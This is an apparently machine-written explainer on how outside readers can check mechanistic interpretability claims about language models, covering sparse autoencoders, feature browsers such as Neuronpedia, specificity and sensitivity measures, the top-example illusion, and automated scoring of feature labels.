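# How readers can check interpretability claims about language models

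## What interpretability claims say, and what a reader needs in order to check them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. Much of it now concerns language models, which are networks that learn from large bodies of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers design the training process, but training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. They publish claims that a particular internal signal stands for a concept, that a chain of signals produced an answer, or that a model suspected it was being tested.

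*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Outsiders can help with the last step, and how much they can do depends on the exact claim and on what its authors have released.

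### The basic terms

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small one-layer model and examines 512 activations per token, one for each artificial neuron. Looking at the neurons one by one reveals little, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One of them was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons.

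A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that somebody claims stands for a concept. A direction is a combination of neurons' activations. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active on Arabic script, although no single neuron in their model corresponds to it.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens:

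$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i f_i}_{\text{sparsity}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one token and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. The reconstruction term adds up the squared errors. The sparsity term adds $\lambda$ for every unit of feature activity, so a feature tends to stay on at a token only where it reduces the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the sparsity term. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies each $f_i$ in the sparsity term by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$. Otherwise training could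 lower the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $\mathbf{d}_i$, without changing the reconstruction.

The formula has no term for concepts, or even for the model's output. Researchers hope that reconstructions with a low value of the objective happen to use meaningful parts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that very different dictionaries can reach similar values, so a low value does not identify one set of features as the model's own. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionary's features do not describe whatever the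 model does with the remainder.

The SAE's features have numbers but no names. A label is a short description added to a feature afterwards, usually by another language model that has processed texts on which the feature is active. Feature 31164353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because it is most active on mentions of the bridge.

An intervention adds, removes or swaps a feature in the model's activations to test whether the output changes as the claim predicts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

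A circuit is a set of connected internal components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers often look for circuits by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the activations, and inserts them one component at a time while the model processes "the capital of France is". Components that move the output from Paris towards Rome belong in the candidate circuit. This test misses components that determine that the answer must be a city, because both answers are cities. A related object, the attribution graph, is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

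### Four kinds of claim, and what would refute them

A claim is worth checking only if some observation could count against it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure. Claims in neighbouring sentences of the same paper can need quite different criteria for success or failure.

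Readers can check the claim that a feature responds to a concept by looking at the feature's specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the concept, and it drops when the feature is active on text without the concept. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active, and it drops when the feature stays at zero on text that contains the concept. In the data of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature's sensitivity was less consistent. In a handful of random examples, it missed the Arabic prefix for "the" five times, and a different Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

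Reading the texts on which a feature is active can expose poor specificity but not poor sensitivity, because it leaves out the misses, the texts on which the feature should be active but isn't. To measure sensitivity, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature was active, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with near-perfect interpretability scores, 82 were active on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples, so the misses seem genuine. The study excluded rare features and features that stopped being active on shortened excerpts,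 which removed about four fifths of the initial sample, and the share with poor sensitivity could be quite different among the excluded features.

The claim that a feature causes a behaviour is separate from the claim that it responds to certain inputs, and evidence about what activates the feature cannot establish it. The causal claim fails if intervening on the feature does not change the behaviour, or if changing an unrelated feature by the same amount has the same effect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tests the two claims separately for a code-error feature. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on a division by zero, and on invalid input to a function, but inactive on the same misspelling in English prose. These observations supported only the claim about what the feature responds to. The researchers then forced the feature to three times its maximum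 on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they forced the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

The claim that a circuit computes an answer is stronger and can be wrong in more ways. The model may still give the answer when the circuit is removed, in which case the circuit was not necessary. The circuit may fail to produce the answer when the rest of the network is disabled. Or another circuit may do just as well, which leaves no grounds for calling this one *the* mechanism. Patching results alone do little to rule out these possibilities. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, note that the choice of metric alone can reverse the ranking of the important components. They also describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave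 contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made the two results incomparable.

The hardest claim to check is that a finding explains how a deployed model acted, for example that it refused a request or behaved well during a safety test because of some internal state. Averages over many prompts are not enough to establish this. The claim fails if the model would have acted the same way on that input with the internal state changed, or if the finding comes from laboratory prompts and doesn't hold in deployment. The presence of a feature is even weaker evidence. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and deception, caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar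 distinction about the explanations that models give of their own answers. If a cue in the prompt swayed the answer, researchers can easily detect the cue in the model's activations because its words are in the prompt, but that does not establish that the cue influenced the explanation.

Joshi and colleagues similarly sort evidence on a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (do A and B occur together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (on this input, would changing A have changed B?), and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. The wording of a claim helps a reader tell which rung it belongs on. "Fires when" and "is decodable from" express an association, "mediates" expresses an effect, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" can imply more than either. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers,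 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure is uncertain because the annotators were language models, they agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and a second pass by the same main annotator under a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. The study did not test whether the claims were true, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as proof that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

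### Why the authors' word is weak evidence

Authors can be entirely honest and still publish an interpretation that is wrong. One reason is the sheer number of candidates. About 65% of the features in the largest Sonnet dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were. If each of those had a one-in-a-million chance of looking like a clean match for some concept by accident, a dozen spurious features would be waiting for whoever searched the list. (The one in a million is only an illustration; nobody knows the real rate.)

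Researchers also choose which features to present instead of sampling them at random. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the features in their detailed case studies for ease of analysis, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a similar notice about its opening examples. Selected examples can show that interpretable features exist, but a reader cannot assume from them that the other features in the dictionary are equally interpretable.

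The usual way to explain a component is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues report that this method often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. In experiments on BERT, an older language model, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. Automatic labelling has the same weakness and can score highly on random structure.

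The review states that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field, and that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones. It recommends that readers treat every description of a component as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts the network's behaviour well. It attributes the shortage of validation to the time and mental labour required, which is at least a reason to think that outsiders with spare time could help.

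Evidence in a paper deserves more weight when it could have contradicted the paper's claim. For example, Bricken and colleagues forced the Arabic feature to its maximum on a prompt of plain numerals to see whether the model would produce Arabic script. An SAE learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output, so this experiment could have gone against them, which a set of well-chosen example texts could hardly have done.

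### What each level of access allows

How far a reader can go beyond the authors' word depends on what the authors have made public.

| What the reader has | What the reader can do | Claims this can test |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own figures | Compare the wording with the evidence shown | None independently, though it exposes a causal claim with no intervention behind it |
| Precomputed data to browse | Look up features and texts that the authors did not pick | That a feature responds to a concept, chiefly its specificity |
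| A tool that accepts the reader's own text | Write new test cases and, in some tools, intervene | Response, including sensitivity; causation, if the tool allows interventions; circuits, one prompt at a time |
| Weights and code | Rerun everything, change the data or the metric, add controls | Response, causation and circuits, in that model |
| The means to repeat the work on another model | Test the claim with new code, data or weights | Whether the claim holds beyond the original set-up |

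Precomputed data usually comes in a feature browser, a public website such as Neuronpedia that shows the texts on which each feature is active, along with related data. Bricken and colleagues published such pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries, as well as a view of all the features active on each token of 25 texts. This view also allows a limited check of sensitivity, because it includes tokens on which a given feature is inactive. A public auditing interface goes further, letting readers run their own text through a model, inspect its internals and change them.

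With weights and code, a reader can attempt a reproduction by rerunning the original analysis with the same code, model and data. A successful reproduction shows that the published procedure produces the published numbers, but not that the procedure was sound, since a rerun repeats any flaw in the design. The same access lets a reader add checks the paper left out, such as a null baseline, which is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find. Tian and colleagues worked with this level of access. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with SAEs that other researchers had already trained on it, and they released their own code. One of the three authors lists a school as an affiliation and another is independent, so the requirements for doing this kind of work are not prohibitive.

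Replication tests the same claim with new code, new data or another model. Bricken and colleagues did a version of this by training a second model from a different random starting point and giving it its own dictionary. They found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. This makes it unlikely that the feature was a quirk of one training run, though the team, data and method were the same. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be false or true only of the first model, or the new attempt may have gone wrong.

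Claude 3 Sonnet was a closed model, meaning that only its developer could inspect it. Readers of *Scaling Monosemanticity* could browse random samples of a feature's activity, but they could not inspect the model's internals on their own text, and Anthropic withheld the model's size and the units on some plots. Checking a claim about how such a model acted on a particular occasion requires the exact input, which an outsider may sometimes obtain, and the weights of that exact version, which only the developer has.

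## How feature browsers show the evidence for a claim

In a feature browser, each feature has its own page. The page has example texts and a label, and it usually also shows which output tokens the feature promotes and how often the feature is active. The label is a guess at what the rest of the page has in common. Readers can check the label against the other panels, though some panels are much better than others at revealing a wrong label.

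### From neuron catalogues to Neuronpedia

The earliest browsers covered neurons. OpenAI Microscope (2020) showed images that strongly activate the neurons of eight vision networks. Neuroscope, a site by the researcher Neel Nanda, listed the texts that most activate each neuron in small language models. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL and published the labels in an online neuron viewer. Anthropic's browsers covered SAE features instead. Bricken and colleagues released one for their one-layer model in October 2023, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* came with one for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024.

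Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI's labelling project and from Neuroscope. It soon became a game in which players competed to label neurons. Lin writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it and rebuilt the site as a platform where researchers can publish their SAEs with a page for every feature.

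Lin released the code on 31 March 2025, along with over four terabytes of data covering 11 models and more than 50 million labels. Anyone can run a private copy, change it, or load their own SAEs into it. The data is probably more useful than the code for checking other people's claims, because readers can download the stored activations and compute statistics that the site doesn't display.

By October 2026 Neuronpedia held over five terabytes of data on about forty models, all open-weight. Its collections include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models with SAEs and transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input). It also hosts Alibaba's Qwen Scope, Fudan University's Llama Scope, and several sets by individual researchers, including SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI contributed circuits from a small model it trained with most weights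 at zero, which makes circuits easier to isolate. Anthropic publishes on the site and helps fund it, so Neuronpedia is not fully independent of the laboratories whose methods it hosts. However, anyone with enough computing power can repeat its calculations on the open models.

### What each panel can confirm or refute

One of Neuronpedia's pages for GPT-2 Small shows two labels for the same feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "words related to the Arabic language", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to the Arabic language". The page also shows that both labels came from the same method, which gives the labelling model a list of tokens with the feature's activation on each. Agreement between the labels is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, since a flaw in the method or its examples would affect both.

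The wording also leaves the concept unclear. It could mean text in Arabic script, English text about the Arabic language, or just the word "Arabic", and the feature would activate on different text in each case. A reader has to choose one meaning before anything on the page can contradict it.

The technical details on the page can sometimes rule out a label, whatever the examples look like. The SAE behind this GPT-2 feature works on the activations entering the model's first layer, which depend only on the token and its position. The feature therefore cannot respond to a passage's topic or to the surrounding words, and any label implying that it does is wrong.

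The top-activating texts are usually the most prominent panel and the source of the label. A label that doesn't fit even these texts is wrong, or at best badly incomplete. If it fits, the reader knows what the feature's strongest activations look like but still knows very little about the rest. The examples printed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* come from each feature's top 20 texts, but the feature's ID links to a larger random sample of its activations, which is better evidence.

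**Samples from lower activation ranges** help readers check whether an interpretation holds beyond a feature's top examples. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that many neurons seem to represent one concept in their top examples but respond to a mixture of concepts at lower activations. They therefore divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. One author then rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Even the features' interpretations fit the stronger intervals better than the weaker ones.

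Intervals of equal width can still mislead readers, because they don't contain equal numbers of tokens. If a feature is weakly active on thousands of tokens and strongly active on a few dozen, showing five examples from each interval will make strong activations look far more common than they are. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by an outside researcher who had also trained SAEs, proposed printing beside each interval the share of the feature's activations that falls in it.

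**Activation density**, the share of all tokens on which the feature is active, gets less attention than it deserves. Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which the concept occurs and $q$ the feature's density. The tokens that have both cannot outnumber the tokens that have either one, so

$$\text{specificity} \le \frac{p}{q}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \le \frac{q}{p}.$$

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues. If a feature labeled "Arabic script" were active on 1% of those tokens, its specificity could be at most 13%, however good its top examples looked. If it were active on 0.013%, it would miss at least nine tenths of the Arabic. This check needs only a rough estimate of how common the concept is, but the estimate has to apply to the same kind of text as the feature's density.

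The number and length of the passages behind a page also affect what readers can learn from it. The Neuronpedia page for the Arabic feature draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would have about three examples there, too few to support any label. Neuronpedia also uses 128-token passages for a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose SAE has a context size of 1,024 tokens, so its examples cannot show what the feature does late in a long document.

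**The promoted output tokens** are the ones whose scores a feature is estimated to raise most. A language model finishes processing each token by giving every possible next token a score, called a logit. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights estimates how much the feature raises or lowers each score. For a feature active on DNA sequences in the one-layer model, the most strongly promoted tokens are fragments such as AGT and GCC. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so the match between these tokens and the feature's label is partly independent of the example texts. Bricken and colleagues tested how often such matches occur by giving Claude a feature's label and asking whether the feature promotes particular tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

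Bricken and colleagues also list ways in which this panel can overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature may be active only where other features make the promoted tokens very unlikely. The calculation simplifies one step of the model, so it may be a poor approximation. A further problem in deeper models is that the estimate skips every layer between the feature and the output. The tokens that the GPT-2 feature suppresses most include "vant" and "Vick", which have no obvious connection with Arabic. This is only weak evidence against the label, because all twelve of the model's layers have yet to process the feature at that point. The same mismatch at the last layer would be much stronger evidence.

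Anthropic's 2023 browser includes a stronger test of effects. For each example text, the researchers set the feature to zero, ran the rest of the model, and underlined the tokens that became more or less likely. In one passage, removing the Arabic feature made the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. This test intervenes on the model, but readers see the results only for the texts and setting that the developers chose. Neuronpedia also lets readers steer models and trace attribution graphs themselves.

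More than any other panel, the **live test box** lets readers check a feature the way its author can. The reader types any text, the site runs it through the model and the SAE, and the page shows the feature's activation on every token. Readers can use it to look for misses, which the other panels leave out. A good test includes the concept in unusual wording or another language, as well as related text that lacks the concept, such as Persian or Urdu for a feature said to detect the Arabic language, or an English article about Arabic grammar for one said to detect Arabic script.

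When the feature is inactive on text that contains the concept, the site's search tool can help explain why. It runs the text through a model and lists the most active features. Another feature may be active where the first is not, as happened with the Arabic prefix that Bricken and colleagues' main feature missed. In that case the model may still represent the concept well, and the mistake is to claim that one feature represents all of it.

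### Why the strongest examples mislead

Problems with top examples were well documented before anyone built an SAE browser. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded the final layer's activations as 768 numbers per sentence. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

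The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, so anyone who had used only one would have had a simple explanation and no reason to doubt it. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meanings of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

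To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the top examples for some direction or a random draw. Two people judged each set. The sets came from 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random draws.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both judges found a pattern | Only one judge found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
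| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The random directions, which BERT's training had not singled out, showed a pattern in their top examples as often as real neurons did. On average, 6.9 of the ten sentences fitted the pattern for random directions, and 6.8 did for neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples was therefore no evidence that a neuron was a special unit of the model. The patterns also changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

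Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset can be unrelated to those in another. Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Within any single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs, so most patterns found in one dataset did not hold across all four.

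The readers contributed to the illusion too. In more than a third of the random sets, one judge found a pattern where the other found none. Judges averaged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, although they did not all see the same sets. These judges were researchers who knew that some of the sets were random. Casual visitors to a feature page, who already have a label in front of them, seem likely to do worse.

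The experiment used whole sentences and an old model, and tested neurons and random directions rather than SAE features. Unlike a random direction, an SAE feature is zero on most text, so the illusion may be weaker for SAEs. Later browsers still adopted several defences against it. Anthropic's pages sample the whole activation range or a random set of activations, and Neuronpedia has its test box.

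The paper's main recommendation was to use several datasets, and the pages have changed less in this respect. Each page still draws its examples from a single dataset: OpenWebText for the GPT-2 feature, the Pile for the Gemma 2 feature, and SlimPajama for Neuronpedia's page on an Arabic feature in Llama 3.1 8B. All three datasets are much more varied than a set of Quora questions. However, the three pages differ in model and SAE as well as text, so a reader who compares them will find it hard to tell what causes a difference. Pasting text from a different source into the test box for a single feature changes only the text, so it is a cleaner check.

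### Counting beyond the top examples

An invented example shows how large the gap between the top examples and the rest can be. Suppose that a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in some collection of text. Of the 100 tokens with the highest activations, 95 fit the label. Of the other 9,900, only 30% do, which is 2,970. Then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{95 + 2{,}970}{10{,}000} \approx 31\%.$$

A reader who stopped at the top 100 would have put it at 95%. If the concept occurs on 20,000 tokens in the same collection, then

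$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{95 + 2{,}970}{20{,}000} \approx 15\%.$$

The feature is off on about 85% of the concept's occurrences, and more than two thirds of its activity is on something else. Its page in a feature browser could still show excellent top examples.

A reader can discover the low specificity with little work. In a random sample of 50 of the 10,000 tokens, about 15 would fit the label, and nineteen times out of twenty the estimate would fall between 18% and 43%. That is too imprecise to publish but precise enough to rule out 95%. Measuring sensitivity takes more effort because the reader has to find occurrences of the concept without using the feature.

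There is a dispute over how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the feature also activates, more weakly, on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of the feature's activations, weak and strong, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match), and it rated the strong ones highly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* focused on the weak activations in the published plot of these ratings. It argued that a typical text where the feature is active is rated "irrelevant", and that the label fits less than 10% of the activations. The 10% is an estimate by eye from that plot, because the underlying counts were not public.

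A reply to the critique objected that all activations should not count equally, since removing weak ones changes the model's predictions less than removing strong ones does. It proposed weighting each token by its activation:

$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} f(t)}{\sum_{t} f(t)}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$, and $C$ is the set of tokens that fit the label. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar argument for their Arabic feature. Most of its total activation falls on Arabic script.

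Weighting is reasonable, but how much it helps depends on how weak the weak activations are. In the invented example, suppose the top 100 tokens have an average activation of 10 and the others an average of 1, whether or not they fit the label. Weighted specificity is then only 36%, because there are so many weak activations. If the others average 0.1, it rises to 63%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a page gives neither the counts nor the weights.

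Which figure matters also depends on how the feature will be used. The top examples are a fair guide for forcing a feature to ten times its maximum, as Anthropic did with the bridge, because that relies mostly on what the feature means at high activations. They are a poorer guide for using a feature as an alarm. In the critique's hypothetical case, developers shut a model down whenever a "code error" feature is active, and weak activations cause constant false alarms. The developers could raise the threshold, but in the invented example, admitting only the top 100 tokens gives a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of about 0.5%. According to the reply, weak activations may also still do something in the model, possibly in combination with other features, so nobody can assume they are harmless noise.

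### An order for checking a page

It makes sense to begin with the checks that cost least and can sink a claim outright.

1. State the claim so that it could fail, including which tokens would count as instances of the concept. Note the layer, the source of the example texts and who or what wrote the label.
2. Compare the feature's density with a rough estimate of how common the concept is. A large mismatch puts a ceiling on specificity or sensitivity before any reading.
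3. Read the top examples. If the label doesn't fit them, there is no need to continue.
4. Take a random sample of activations, or examples from every range, and count how many fit. It is best to decide what each text is about before looking at the label again.
5. Enter new text in the test box, with instances of the concept, near misses, and passages from a source that the page did not use.
6. Look at the promoted tokens and any ablation results if the claim is about what the feature does. Disagreement here is a reason to test the effect directly, especially when the feature is in a late layer.

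To check a claim about a whole dictionary, such as that most of its features are interpretable, readers need randomly chosen features as well as randomly chosen texts. Bricken and colleagues put a random sort in their browser for this purpose and invited readers to use it to repeat the team's own ratings.

Readers can't carry out the fifth step on a closed model, because the browser contains only what the developer computed. The critique of *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested testing sensitivity by searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence. A reader could do this in an afternoon on an open model with a public SAE, but for Claude 3 Sonnet, the critique's author could only ask Anthropic to do it.

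Readers may also be unable to search a full dictionary for features. The same critique looked for counterparts to 22 safety-related features, which Anthropic had listed for its smallest Sonnet dictionary, in the published list for the largest. It found 7 and concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter doubted that the lists were complete and estimated an 80% chance that a full search of the larger dictionary would find more counterparts. Neither side could run that search without Anthropic's help.

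## How feature labels are scored, and how the scores mislead

A single SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write nearly all the labels in feature browsers. Language models score them too. Neuronpedia displays these scores for some labels, and researchers use average scores to compare SAE designs. The meaning of a high score depends on the texts in the test and on what the grading model had to do with them, but readers may mistake it for proof that somebody has already checked the label.

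According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems are OpenAI's simulation method, introduced in 2023, and Delphi, a much cheaper open-source pipeline from the research group EleutherAI.

### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe how Delphi works. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they collected 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed their activations. They then prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to describe concisely what the passages had in common. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

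A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. When the researchers used only the feature's strongest activations, the labels were concise and good at excluding inactive text, but they fitted weaker activations poorly. Passages from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more of the feature's activity, though some were too broad to be useful. A test that also uses only the strongest activations would not reveal this difference, because it would have the same bias as the examples used to write the label.

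### Testing whether a label predicts activity

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring. A language model, the scorer, receives a label and some texts, and predicts how active the feature or neuron is on every token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

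Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, the bars denote averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all test texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its labels for 307,200 GPT-2 XL neurons scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the labels accounted for most of those neurons' strongest activity.

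Paulo and colleagues estimated that predicting a number for every token, one token at a time, would cost $18,700 for 100,000 features, using Llama 70B and 100 texts per feature. They proposed two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, which would cost $588 and $676.

In detection, the scorer receives the label and a mixture of active and inactive texts, and judges whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are on active tokens in some texts and on other tokens in the rest. Both tests produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy:

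$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active texts accepted}}{\text{active texts}}+\frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{inactive texts}}\right)$$

For fuzzing, correctly and incorrectly marked texts take the place of active and inactive ones. Guessing gives 50%.

The two tests can disagree in informative ways. Suppose a feature is active on a common word only in certain contexts, but its label names just the word. The label would do well in fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but worse in detection because the word also appears in many texts where the feature is inactive. With a rarer word, even detection may not reveal the problem. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only in some contexts, with a label that covers the word in general. A simulator could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because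 few texts in the test would contain a "stop" that leaves the feature inactive.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced human evaluations typically use only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable.

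### Scoring effects, and scoring without a label

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score is only 0.6. For such features they devised intervention scoring. They generate one continuation of a prompt normally and another while changing the feature, and then measure how probable the scorer finds the label after reading each:

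$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log p(z \mid y_{\text{changed}}) - \log p(z \mid y_{\text{normal}})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the label, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a continuation of it, and the average runs over prompts. A positive score means the intervention made the label more probable. A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same words every time, which makes almost any feature easy to label. The researchers therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

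Real features with their own labels had higher intervention scores than features of an untrained SAE or real features with randomly assigned labels. Features with low fuzzing scores also tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature whose label poorly predicts where it activates may still have an effect on the model's output that can be described. The intervention score does not show that the feature has this effect at the strengths it reaches on ordinary text.

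All these methods combine two questions: whether the feature has a recognisable pattern, and whether the label describes it. To separate them, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label. In their intruder test, the judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature at about the same strength, and has to pick out the inactive one. The score is the share of correct picks, averaged over ten bands of activation strength:

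$$\text{intruder score} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\text{accuracy}_d$$

Guessing would score 20% on this test. On 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, human judges averaged 65% overall and 78% in the strongest bands. The judges were the researchers, which may have raised their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human judges' scores. A feature that scores well on this test but badly on detection probably has a recognisable pattern but a poor label.

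Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method in which a small model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. For an active text with embedding $\mathbf{q}$, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^{+})-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^{-})\right)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i^{+}$ are embeddings of other active texts, $\mathbf{e}_i^{-}$ are embeddings of inactive ones, and the cosine measures similarity. They made the mirror-image calculation for inactive texts. The final score measures how well these differences separate active from inactive texts, with 0.5 for guessing. It reached only 0.64 to 0.70 for the strongest activations and stayed close to 0.5 for the others, probably because the embeddings reflect a passage's general subject more than the token that activates the feature.

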